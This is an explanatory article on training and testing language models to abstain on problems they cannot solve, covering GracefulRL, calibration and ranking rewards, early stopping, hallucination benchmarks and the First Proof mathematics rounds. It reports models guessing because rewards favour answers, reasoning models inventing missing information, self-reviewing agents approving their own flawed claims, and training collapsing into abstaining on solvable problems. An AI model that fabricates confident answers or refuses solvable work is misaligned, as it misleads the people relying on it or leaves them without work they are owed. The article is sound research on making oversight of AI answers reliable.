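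Kalai and his co-authors propose that each question tell the model to answer only if it is more than, for example, 75% confident, and state the matching penalty for errors. Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used penalties in this way. If the penalty is hidden, its size determines whether a model scores better by answering more often or abstaining more often. If it is stated, the same policy is best at every threshold, which is to answer only when confidence exceeds the threshold. They want mainstream tests, such as the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench, to adopt this change because a few extra tests of honesty would have little effect alongside hundreds of tests of accuracy. But the small models that Moon tested largely ignored a stated threshold, so developers would probably have to use a new scoring rule in training as well as testing.

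### Why a reward for abstaining can backfire

The obvious remedy is to reward abstention during training. Arora and colleagues use the scheme that gives 1 for a success, $c$ for an abstention and 0 for an error. The best policy is to answer only when the chance of success is above $c$, but they found that ordinary training often fails to produce that policy.

Policy-gradient methods, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models, sample several responses to each problem and make the responses with above-average rewards more likely. Suppose that early in training the model solves 10% of the problems it tries, and $c$ is 0.4. Abstaining then has a higher average reward than trying, so the model abstains more and more. That would be sensible if its skill were fixed, but training is supposed to improve its skill, and a model that tries fewer problems has fewer successes to learn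 from.

The mathematics shows how the model gets stuck. Let $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ be the probabilities of success, abstention (the "fallback") and error on a problem. Let $g_S$, $g_F$ and $g_E$ be the average directions in which to change the model's parameters to make responses of each kind more likely. The gradient of each probability is the probability times its direction, so the gradient of the expected reward is

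$$\nabla(p_S + c\,p_F) = p_S\,g_S + c\,p_F\,g_F.$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so their gradients sum to zero. Using this to replace $p_F\,g_F$ gives

$$\nabla(p_S + c\,p_F) = (1-c)\,p_S\,g_S - c\,p_E\,g_E.$$

If the model abstains 99.9% of the time, $p_S$ and $p_E$ add up to 0.001. The gradient is then tiny, even though a much better policy may exist. The gradient is also tiny when the model almost always errs.

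Arora and colleagues demonstrated the problem by using RLOO, a standard policy-gradient method, to train a small network to move through mazes. Reaching the goal counted as a success, retreating to an easily reached safe square as an abstention, and hitting a wall or running out of time as an error. When $c$ was 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square. When $c$ was 0.2, close to its initial success rate, it still reached the goal sometimes but soon stopped improving. At every value they tried from 0.3 up, it learned to always go to the safe square. Every maze could be solved within the time limit, so the network was abstaining on solvable problems. When they added a reward for varied behaviour, success still fell to zero at every strength of that reward they tried.

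### An objective that keeps the successes alive

Their method, GracefulRL, replaces the expected reward with a weighted sum of logarithms:

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E).$$

The first term favours success, and the second favours any outcome other than an error. Taking the logarithm of $p_S$ divides its gradient by $p_S$, which cancels the factor that made the gradient vanish. Near a policy that always abstains, the new gradient is close to $(1-c)\,g_S$, which does not shrink as successes become rarer. For example, a toy model with one adjustable number per outcome might abstain 98% of the time, succeed 1% of the time, and err 1% of the time. With $c = 0.4$, the gradient for the success number is 0.006 under the expected reward and 0.594 under the logarithms.

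In practice, the algorithm counts outcomes among a batch of attempts at the same problem. If there are $N_S$ successes and $N_F$ abstentions, each success gets a weight of $(1-c)/N_S + c/(N_S+N_F)$, each abstention gets $c/(N_S+N_F)$ and each error gets 0. The algorithm then subtracts the average weight. (Arora and colleagues also add a small constant to the denominators, which steadies training when successes are rare.) Suppose $c$ is 0.4 and 32 attempts produce one success, 20 abstentions and 11 errors:

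| Outcome | Reward minus average, ordinary method | Weight minus average, GracefulRL |
|---|---|---|
| Success | +0.72 | +0.59 |
| Abstention | +0.12 | −0.01 |
| Error | −0.28 | −0.03 |

The ordinary method makes all 20 abstentions more likely, and together they outweigh the single success. GracefulRL reinforces only the success.

This protection depends on sampling a success, because the proof assumes exact gradients, whereas real training estimates them from a finite batch. If all 32 attempts at a problem are abstentions, they all have the same weight, and the model learns nothing from that problem. In the maze with $c = 0.8$, training collapsed into constant abstention with 16 or 32 attempts per maze, but with 64 the model still solved some mazes.

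The logarithms also change which policy is best. Suppose that trying a problem succeeds with a fixed probability $q$, and the model can choose only the share $a$ of the time that it tries. Then $p_S = aq$ and $p_E = a(1-q)$, and the objective is highest at

$$a = \frac{1-c}{1-q},$$

or at $a = 1$ if $q$ is at least $c$. So the model should always try when its chance is at least $c$, as under the original reward. When its chance is lower, it should still guess some of the time. With $c = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$, it would try 22% of the time, although never trying would earn more of the original reward. On problems where no attempt in the batch succeeds, the first term drops out and the updates only favour abstention over error, so the model can still learn to give up on those completely.

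### What GracefulRL achieved

Arora and colleagues trained two small open models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They trained each model on five levels of caution at once, from $c = 0$ to $c = 0.8$, and marked the level with a sentence at the end of the problem. The sentence for $c = 0$ was "Be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure," and the one for $c = 0.8$ was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing."

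On AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, changing from the most optimistic sentence to the most careful one cut the 4-billion-parameter model's error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. With ordinary RLOO and $c = 0.4$, the smaller model learned to abstain on every training problem. With GracefulRL, it solved 21% and abstained on 58%.

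The AIME result is impressive, but the model still guesses more than its own reward justifies. An error rate of 79.1% means it solved at most 20.9% of the problems in optimistic mode, and so at most 17.8% in careful mode. At most two thirds of its careful answers were therefore right, and its average reward at $c = 0.8$ was at most 0.76, below the 0.80 it would have received by never answering. The logarithmic objective permits this kind of leftover guessing. The model would still be useful to someone who values an abstention at 0.5, if it answered nearly everything in optimistic mode.

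All the training problems and AIME problems had answers that a program could check. The reward requires such answers, so the developer cannot train on a problem that nobody can solve, because nobody can tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Abstention on such problems has to generalize from training on the checkable ones.

A test on other subjects gives limited evidence that it might. On AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable and unanswerable questions from fields such as history, medicine and geography, the average F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at $c = 0.2$ to 0.677 at $c = 0.8$. F1 combines the share of abstentions that were correct with the share of unanswerable questions that the model abstained on. An ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 0.590. However, 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable, so a system that abstained on everything would score about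 0.62 on the pooled questions. The benchmark also counts any question that has an answer as answerable, however hard it is, so a model loses points for rightly abstaining on a problem beyond its ability. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well a model abstains on hard problems.

GracefulRL also works when the model has to act in several steps. In a version of Minesweeper, revealing a mine was an error, clearing the board was a success, and reaching the turn limit without doing either was the fallback. With $c = 0$, the model succeeded in 67.4% of games and made errors in 17.0%. With $c = 0.5$, success rose to 77.4% and errors fell to 6.0%. For a model trained only to win, hitting a mine is no worse than running out of turns, so it has reason to gamble when few turns remain. Consistent with this, the errors of the model trained with $c = 0$ were concentrated late in the game. Arora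 and colleagues suggest that the fallback reward steered the model towards safer boards from which it could still win. All the boards could be solved without guessing, so caution sacrifices fewer wins here than it would on problems that require a risk.

### Training confidence and choosing the threshold later

GracefulRL fixes the levels of caution before training. Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR, leaves that choice until afterwards. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1, and earns

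$$\text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2,$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one with full confidence earns −1. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest when $q = p$, so the model should report its true chance of being right. The developer can then have it abstain whenever $q$ is below any threshold.

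When a model reports its confidence accurately, its expected reward is $p^2$, where $p$ is its chance of solving the problem. It still gains from solving more problems, but not much on those it usually gets wrong. Raising its chance from 10% to 20% adds 0.03, compared with 0.10 under a reward for correctness alone. This may help explain why, when Arora and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter model with RLCR, its accuracy on AIME peaked after about 400 steps and then fell, while its confidence scores generally kept getting better. The smaller model reported only confidences of 0, 0.1 or 0.2 on the training problems, which leaves a developer very few thresholds to choose from.

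At every level of caution in their comparison, GracefulRL had a higher success rate than RLCR and the same or a lower error rate. But they trained RLCR with RLOO and GracefulRL with its own update rule, so the difference may come partly from the training method rather than the goal. They suggest that training RLCR with logarithmic updates might preserve more of its accuracy.

### Training the ranking directly

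Calibrated confidence is not enough to decide which questions to answer. A model that reports 60% for every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Another model might report 52% for every right answer and 51% for every wrong one. It is badly calibrated, but a threshold between 51% and 52% separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

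Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, therefore trained the ranking itself. Their method, RLSR, rewards a smaller area under the risk-coverage curve. It pools the answers to many problems and ranks them from least to most confident. The answer at rank $r$ out of $N$ has the weight

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{1}{N-1} + \cdots + \frac{1}{N-r+1}.$$

The model gains an answer's weight if the answer is right and loses it if the answer is wrong. With four answers, the weights are 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08 from least to most confident, so the model loses over eight times as much for a wrong answer at the top of the ranking as for one at the bottom. The total expected reward is highest when the most confident answers are the most likely to be right. The formula rewards the correct order of confidence levels but not their accuracy.

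They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on a version of HotPotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of evidence. In this version, some of the evidence may be missing or distracting. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other datasets, including trivia, science and mathematics. In the table, risk is the area under the risk-coverage curve, and calibration error is the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better for both. The "top 10%" columns give accuracy on the tenth of questions where the model was most confident.

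| Training | Risk, similar questions | Calibration error, similar questions | Top 10%, similar questions | Risk, other datasets | Top 10%, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.57 | 46.0% | 0.44 | 59.1% |
| Correctness only | 0.56 | 0.56 | 45.5% | 0.47 | 52.6% |
| RLCR | 0.51 | 0.05 | 53.5% | 0.46 | 53.5% |
| RLSR | 0.44 | 0.24 | 66.0% | 0.41 | 62.0% |

RLCR had by far the most accurate confidence levels, but RLSR was better at selecting right answers. To check that RLSR's advantage was not just due to a difference in accuracy, Luo and colleagues looked only at questions that all the trained models got right or all got wrong. RLCR's average confidence was 0.45 on the right answers and 0.39 on the wrong ones, while RLSR's averages were 0.89 and 0.52. RLSR's advantage was smaller after training on mathematics, where the risk on similar problems was 0.26 for RLCR and 0.24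 for RLSR.

The columns for other datasets matter more for hard problems because they show what happens when the questions change. On those datasets, both correctness training and RLCR made selection worse than in the untrained model. RLSR improved selection only when the ranking pool was large. The risk was 0.41 with 48 problems in each pool and 0.47 with 32, which is worse than the untrained model. The increase in risk was mainly on the two mathematics datasets.

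### Stopping a chain of reasoning early

A model that reasons at length may show signs of failure partway through. Davidov and colleagues use a small network to estimate the chance of success after each token, and they stop the reasoning when the estimate falls below the value of abstaining. To train the network to do this, they label every partial solution with whether its final answer was right.

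With perfect estimates, this rule does at least as well as always finishing or deciding from the question alone, but it can still stop too soon. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1, abstaining is worth 0.3, and the model has a 0.25 chance of success, but the next step will show for certain whether its method works. The rule stops, because 0.25 is less than 0.3. Waiting one step and abstaining only if the method fails would earn $0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.475$. Davidov and colleagues acknowledge this value of waiting when they compare their rule with rules that decide at a fixed later point. They prove that their rule is optimal only if the underlying model is already as good as possible.

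On OlympiadBench, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 43% of the time when it always answered. When the stopping rule made it abstain on 90% of the problems, it was right on 91% of the rest, compared with 75% for the best alternative. Another alternative, fine-tuning the model to indicate before starting or at a fixed early point whether it should abstain, often did no better than never abstaining. The stopping rule uses computation because it waits for some of the reasoning, but at a 90% abstention rate it saved 92% to 95% as many tokens as a similar network that read only the question.

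A network trained on grade-school problems from GSM8K worked almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained on OlympiadBench itself. This is the most relevant result for easy-to-hard generalization, and it suggests that the network learned signs of failure that the two kinds of problem share. A developer can make a model abstain on a chosen share of new problems using only their scores, by setting the cut-off at a percentile. But the developer cannot know how accurate the remaining answers are without grading some of them.

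Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, use the words in the reasoning rather than internal states. They compared solutions to ordinary GSM8K problems with solutions to versions that lacked necessary information, and extracted 102 telltale phrases, such as "impossible to determine". One of their rules checks the density of these phrases every 250 tokens and stops the reasoning if it is unusually high. To set the cut-off, the developer records the highest density in each of a set of solutions to well-posed problems. With 99 such solutions and a 5% limit on false alarms, the cut-off is the 95th smallest of these values.

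This works without access to the model's internals and needs no examples of bad questions from the new subject. But it tests for missing information, and a hard problem may contain all the information needed to solve it. The guarantee limits how often the rule stops on well-posed problems like those used to set the cut-off. Stopping on a hard but well-posed problem therefore counts as a false alarm, even if the model would have answered it wrongly.

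### Signs that the training has gone wrong

During training, a model can collapse into abstaining almost always or almost never, and this can happen late. Arora and colleagues tried to stabilize ordinary training by keeping the reward for abstaining below the model's current success rate. The 1.7-billion-parameter model still almost stopped abstaining after about 260 steps. The larger model seemed to be learning well as its abstentions rose to roughly 30%, but they suddenly fell below 0.5% around step 850. By the end, it was wrong on about 57% of its training attempts. A developer who tracked only the success rate could miss this, so plotting successes, abstentions and errors separately throughout training is better.

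A model can also abstain so often that it is of little use. Luo and colleagues tested their HotPotQA models on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a target accuracy of 75%. When the models answered every question, they got 57% to 59% right. The model trained only for correctness could not reach the target at any threshold. RLSR reached 78.9%, but it answered only 38 questions, 3% of the test set, and got 30 right. With so few answers, its true accuracy could plausibly be as low as 66%. RLCR missed the target, getting 13 right of the 18 questions it answered. A hospital using either RLSR or RLCR would have to send nearly every question to a specialist.

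The hardest failure to notice is when a model becomes cautious because of a question's wording rather than its difficulty. GracefulRL deliberately ties caution to a sentence in the prompt, so a user who happens to write "be careful" might get more abstentions than intended. The model's stated reasons for abstaining are also not always informative. On one problem about marbles, it abstained after deriving that the product of two whole numbers was 5/3, a clear sign of a mistake. On another, it said that it could not finish "within the time allowed", although the question mentioned no time limit.

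Problems with known answers provide a better test. A developer can measure how often the model solves each problem when told to be optimistic, and then see which ones it declines when told to be careful. When told to be careful, the model declined about 73% of the AIME problems. If it had chosen them at random, its success rate would also have fallen by about 73%, from around 21% to 6%. The rate fell only to about 18%, so although the instruction determined how much the model abstained, which problems it declined depended strongly on whether it could solve them.

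## How well current models recognize problems they cannot solve

The AIME results came from a small model that researchers had trained to abstain. An overseer is more likely to use a large commercial model, and the public evidence on those comes from tests that give a model different reasons to abstain:

- Missing facts: the answer exists, but the model never learned it, as with a stranger's birthday.
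- Unanswerable questions: nobody could give a definite answer, often because the question leaves something out. An owner might ask how much of a drug to give a dog when the prescription is per kilogram, without giving the dog's weight.
- Hard problems: the question is complete and has an answer, but the model's reasoning may go wrong, as with the fraction puzzle.

The warning signs differ too. A careful reader can see that the dog question leaves out the weight. A model that never learned a birthday may spread its probability over many dates. But a model can write a flawed proof as fluently and confidently as a sound one, so its success at recognizing unknown facts or incomplete questions is weak evidence that it will notice when a problem is too hard for it.

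### Missing facts

The testing company Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), the October version of this test, defines a hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong} + \text{partly right} + \text{not attempted}}.$$

The rate's denominator is the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly. In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, answering 68% of all questions correctly.

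When Fable did not answer a question correctly, it usually gave a wrong answer instead of declining. It answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its net score (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) was 46, so it answered about 22% incorrectly. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 32% of questions it did not get right, was therefore about 69%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 65% to 73%.

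The same arithmetic gives the breakdown for Gemini 4 Carbon, which had the best net score, 54. The last row of the table describes a hypothetical tiny model that can answer almost nothing correctly and declines almost every question. The error rate in the last column leaves out partly right answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Error rate among answers |
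|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Tiny model (invented) | 1% | 1% | 98% | 1% | 50% |

The tiny model has a lower hallucination rate than any real model that Artificial Analysis lists among the leaders, but it answers only one question in fifty and gets half of those wrong. Reporting coverage makes this obvious, and it matters for Gemini 4 Argon too. Argon's net score was not among the top three. Given its 4% hallucination rate, this means it got at most about 49% of the questions right. Its low hallucination rate is a real achievement, but it gave far fewer correct answers than Fable did.

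A model's hallucination rate can also rise when the model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its rate is 10 out of 50, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and declines 10. Its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%, although it makes no more errors. Part of the gap between Fable and Carbon may arise because Fable knows more. But Fable also gives nearly five times as many wrong answers, which this effect cannot explain.

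Which of the two models is more useful depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which matches a confidence threshold of 50%. With the three-point penalty for a 75% threshold, Fable scores 2 per 100 questions and Carbon scores 45. With the nine-point penalty for a 90% threshold, they score −130 and 18. Fable scores higher than Carbon only if the penalty is less than about half a point. These scores are for the models as tested, but a developer could make Fable more cautious by setting a threshold on an external score.

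The questions seem to be a fair sample of what they are meant to measure. Artificial Analysis keeps some of them private, and across 86 models the average net score was only 0.2 points lower on public questions than on private ones. Models that had memorized the public questions would have scored higher on them. Older results can't be compared with those from the October version, which dropped questions that had become too easy and so lowered most models' scores.

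### Unanswerable questions

The largest test of whether models decline unanswerable questions dates from 2025. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. They sorted the reasons for abstaining into six groups:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question assumes something false
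- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
- the background information is incomplete
- the user's intention is unclear

For mathematics and science, they took ordinary test questions that began with background and deleted everything before the final question. The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. Because a model that always abstains has perfect recall, they also measured the share of abstentions that were justified, which was generally high.

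The study tested 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and open models from Meta and Alibaba. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with no known answer to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones, and average recall barely changed across versions of Meta's Llama with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

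Surprisingly, training models to reason at length made them abstain less. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Abstention fell by 24% on average, and it fell even on mathematics and science, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. The reasoning models often invented the missing information, and their chains of reasoning expressed more doubt than their final answers did. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models' internal states reflect whether a problem is solvable, but the models fail to abstain when it is not.

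Two other comparisons in AbstentionBench suggest the same thing. Tülu 3's developers released a copy of each model in the family after every stage of training, and the models abstained less after the stage of reinforcement learning that rewarded verifiably correct answers. When Kirichenko and colleagues let one of the reasoning models think for longer, its accuracy rose while its abstention rate stayed level or fell. Rewarding correct answers gives models an incentive to guess, and all these results are consistent with that.

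But the 24% figure comes from only two pairs of models. In both, the researchers cut off the reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and forced a final answer, which may discourage abstaining. For o1, extra reasoning had mixed effects. A small language model classified which responses were abstentions. Its labels matched human labels 88% of the time on responses from two non-reasoning models. The direction of the result is fairly convincing because several comparisons agree, but its size could easily differ for other models.

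It also no longer describes the models people use. None of the 20 models is among the leaders on AA-Omniscience today, and developers have had over a year to respond. In 2026 experiments by Arora and colleagues, a small model's AbstentionBench score rose with its instructed level of caution, which shows that reinforcement learning does not have to reduce abstention if the reward gives credit for it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found a simple partial remedy, a system prompt describing when to abstain, which raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models without many more unjustified abstentions.

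Of the six groups, models did best on questions that nobody can answer, which are the closest to hard problems. This is only partly reassuring, because many such questions are recognizable by topic. A question labeled unanswerable may also later be answered. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system called Ansatz that proved a conjecture by Jamison about which trees (networks without loops) have the largest subtrees on average. The proof checker Lean verified the proof. A benchmark that had listed the conjecture as unanswerable would now count a correct answer as a failure to abstain.

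### Research mathematics with no penalty for errors

Unpublished research problems are a better test of whether a model notices that it cannot solve a complete, answerable question. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) took ten such problems from their own research, released them on February 5, 2026, and published their solutions eight days later. The models had to write full proofs, but this first round had no enforced rules or official grades.

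Google DeepMind entered Aletheia, an agent in which one component writes proofs and another checks them. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, ran two versions of it, A and B, on different base models, and asked mathematicians to judge the results:

| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | correct | correct |
| 5 | correct | misread the question |
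| 7 | critical flaw | correct |
| 8 | inadequate | correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 | correct | correct |
| 10 | correct | correct |
| 1, 3, 4, 6 | no solution | no solution |

Both versions of Aletheia returned no solution for the same four of the ten problems. If each version's four blanks had fallen at random, the chance of a match would have been 1 in 210, so the blanks depended on the problems. Not all of the blanks were decisions to abstain. Aletheia sometimes wrote "No solution found" and sometimes ran out of time. Version B produced a proof for problem 3, but a final checking step marked it wrong and removed it.

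The blanks also did not mean that models could not solve the problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that an internal model's proofs of problems 4 and 6 had a high chance of being correct.

Among the six problems that versions A and B answered, A had two bad solutions and B had one. The final checking step removed one proof but let these three through, after asking for a revision of A's answer to problem 7. Feng and colleagues describe the combined result as six out of six, because at least one version solved each problem. But they relied partly on their own expertise to choose the better solution, and an overseer who cannot judge the proofs doesn't have that expertise.

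Problem 7 suggests one reason why checking gets less reliable as problems get harder. It took about ten times as much computation as the team had previously seen, partly because the proofs needed more rounds to get past the checker. Suppose that a checker passes 90% of correct proofs and 5% of wrong ones, and that the system keeps trying until something passes. If half of its attempts are correct, the share of accepted proofs that are correct is

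$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.05} \approx 95\%.$$

If only 1% of its attempts are correct, the share is about 15% with the same checker, because there are more wrong proofs that the checker could mistakenly accept.

Limiting the number of attempts can be a useful form of abstention even when the system cannot detect that it is failing. With a limit of four attempts, this system would return nothing 79% of the time on the harder problem and 8% on the easier one. A long search is only a warning sign, however, since version B's long search on problem 7 produced a correct proof.

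OpenAI published its model's attempts at all ten problems, and for some of them staff chose the best of several attempts. The company first believed that its proof of problem 2 was probably correct, but concluded that it was wrong after the organizers' commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. Both versions of Aletheia had solved the same problem. The people reading OpenAI's proof were overconfident as well. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, Abouzaid describes how difficult it was to check the answers from the first round.

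In the second round, which the organizers ran themselves, *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested systems on ten new problems. Two or three referees read each submission, and a proof passed if it needed at most minor revisions. According to the decisions that Jiang and colleagues reproduce, four teams submitted 39 proofs, of which 17 passed, three needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. Three of the ten problems went unsolved, yet all four systems submitted proofs for each of them.

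The only blank in the second round was an accident. ProofCouncil, a system that calls several models and has them check one another's work, submitted nothing for problem 6 because requests to OpenAI's servers repeatedly timed out, according to *ProofCouncil* (2026). Two other teams' proofs of that problem were essentially flawless. Blanks can result from technical failures like this one, so counting them as abstentions requires checking the logs first.

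### Research mathematics with a penalty for errors

In the second round, a system lost nothing by submitting a doubtful proof, so its failure to abstain may reflect the scoring more than what it could recognize. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores in the third round, in October 2026, to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. Thirty experts graded the proofs without knowing which system had written them. Correctness scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 for a missing proof, and a proof counted as correct if its average score was at least 0.5.

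First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems. One was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a single prompt. The other four were harnesses, meaning software that calls one or more models many times. They were ProofCouncil, MerLean, Anthropic's Siege (which uses Claude Opus 5.5), and Humanize (which uses the open model Kimi K3). Only Siege left problems unsubmitted. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval for each system's true success rate on problems like those it submitted.

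| System | Submitted | Correct | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 10 | 9 | 90% | 55% to over 99% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| Siege | 5 | 3 | 60% | 15% to 95% |
| MerLean | 10 | 4 | 40% | 12% to 74% |
| Humanize | 10 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 31% |

Siege declined half of the problems and still got two of its five submissions wrong. If each correct proof earns 1 point and each incorrect one −1, which is harsher than the real averages, Siege scores 1, MerLean −2 and Humanize −10. MerLean had one more correct proof than Siege but scores lower because it also submitted six incorrect ones. GPT-6 Astra scores 4 and ProofCouncil 8, so the best results under this penalty came from solving more problems.

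ProofCouncil missed only one problem in the whole set, so it solved at least four of the five that Siege declined. Siege's abstentions are therefore less impressive than if the problems had been impossible, but they may still have been right, because Siege might have failed on all five. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell from the scores, because there were no proofs to grade. A better design would ask each system to attempt every problem and state separately which proofs it would submit. Referees could then grade both groups and count the correct proofs that each system would have withheld.

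Siege may have declined the harder problems, but the evidence is weak. Jiang and colleagues ran Ansatz with GPT-6 Astra on the same ten problems, and at first it failed on problems 4 and 9, both of which Siege had declined. If Siege had declined five problems at random, it would have declined both 22% of the time.

### What ten problems can support

Ten problems are enough to show that Aletheia does not always recognize its failures, because each version produced at least one bad proof. They can also reveal very large differences in ability. If ProofCouncil and Humanize were equally good, the probability of a nine-to-nothing split in ProofCouncil's favour would be about 1 in 17,000.

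Most comparisons of abstention need far more data. The intervals for Siege and ProofCouncil overlap widely, and if the two were equally accurate on the proofs they submitted, Siege would do at least this badly by chance about 24% of the time. The results also cannot establish whether negative scoring caused Siege to abstain, because Siege did not take part in the second round and the systems that took part in both rounds changed their underlying models in between.

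Even the better design would not settle much with one batch. Suppose that referees had graded Siege's attempts at the five declined problems and found every one of them wrong, the best possible outcome for its judgement. Siege would have three correct proofs in ten attempts, all among the five it chose to submit. With random choices this would happen with probability

$$\frac{\binom{5}{3}}{\binom{10}{3}} = \frac{10}{120} \approx 8\%,$$

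which misses the usual 5% standard. Had all five submitted proofs been correct and all five declined ones wrong, the probability would have been 0.4%. So a single batch can confirm excellent judgement but cannot distinguish moderately good judgement from luck.

Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of a system's submitted proofs are wrong would take even longer, because it requires at least 29 correct proofs in a row, or three perfect batches. The system would also have to stay the same throughout, but ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each improved by two problems between June and October.

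The problems also differ from the hardest ones an overseer might face. The organizers chose problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages, so referees could compare each AI proof with a human one. The results are weak evidence of how often a system would recognize failure on a problem with no known solution.

### When models review their own steps

There is more data on the intermediate claims inside proofs. Ansatz normally has several workers, which are copies of a language model, and a separate verifier that must accept each claim before other workers can build on it. Jiang and colleagues tested a version without the verifier on the ten second-round problems. Each worker reviewed its own claims using the verifier's instructions.

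When the workers reviewed their own 831 claims, they rejected 3. A verifier that had taken no part in the work then checked 206 of the accepted claims and rejected 20. The verifier is also a language model and may be mistaken, but even if only a quarter of its rejections were right, the workers had missed at least 5 errors in this sample, more than they caught in the whole set.

The rejections were more common on the problems where the system failed:

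| Outcome with self-review | Problems | Claims checked again | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 6 | 128 | 7 (5%) |
| Marked solved, then withdrawn after the second check | 1 | 23 | 3 (13%) |
| Not solved | 3 | 55 | 10 (18%) |

This is what we would expect from the earlier arithmetic, since a lenient checker lets through more errors when more of the claims are wrong. The sample was not random, and the three unsolved problems varied a lot: one of 22 claims was rejected on one problem, and four of 12 on another. Still, the pattern is a problem for a system that decides whether to abstain by reviewing its own work, because its approval is least reliable on the hardest problems.

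A separate verifier can make a system withhold a solution. On one problem in probability theory, the normal version of Ansatz accumulated 4,102 accepted claims over two long runs, but its verifier never accepted a complete solution. Three of the four teams in the official test submitted proofs for the same problem, and the editors rejected them. Jiang and colleagues still count Ansatz's partial result as a pass, and a language model judged its nine full solutions. Its reported score of ten out of ten is therefore not comparable with the referees' totals for the other systems.

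## What an overseer gains from flagged problems

Suppose an overseer has 1,000 hard problems and a model that would get 400 of them wrong. A detector flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones, and the model abstains on every flagged problem. The detector flags 320 errors and 120 correct answers, or 440 problems in all. The overseer receives the other 560 answers, of which 80 are wrong, so the selective risk is 14%, compared with 40% if the model had answered everything. If the detector flags only half of the errors and still flags 20% of the right answers, the model abstains on 320 problems and gives 680 answers, of which 200, or 29%, are wrong.

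An overseer who cannot check hard answers sees only that there are 440 flags and 560 answers, not that 14% of those answers are wrong. A much worse detector, one that catches half of the errors and flags 40% of the correct answers, would also flag 440 problems, but 200 of its 560 remaining answers, or 36%, would be wrong.

The 440 flagged problems still need answers, and an algorithm like Rejectron might flag all 1,000 if they don't overlap with the training data.

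### Spending the experts' time

Suppose an expert needs two hours for each flagged problem and can find an answer and show that it is right for 60% of them. Going through all the flagged problems would take 880 hours and leave 176 unsolved. An expert with 200 hours can look at 100 flagged problems. About 73 of these will be errors, and the expert will correct about 44. If the expert picked 100 of the 1,000 problems at random instead, only 40 would be errors and the expert would correct 24.

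With the detector that catches only half of the errors, the expert would still correct about 38. A weaker detector therefore makes little difference to a short review queue, but it raises the number of errors in the answers that nobody reviews from 80 to 200.

The 60% may be optimistic. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) gave the same questions to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, and to more than 420 people recruited online. On the questions where the model was least confident, the people's majority answer was right 28.4% of the time and the model's answer 37.7%. Routing questions to people based on confidence raised overall accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. Even perfect routing would have reached only about 78%, because people were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions.

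In the 1,000-problem example, the model would be right on 27% of the flagged problems, so replacing its answers with a person's helps only if the person gets more of them right. The people in the study were not specialists, and Xu and colleagues say experts might give a very different result. An expert who can tell when a problem is still unsettled can also leave it open, which avoids replacing a right answer with a wrong one.

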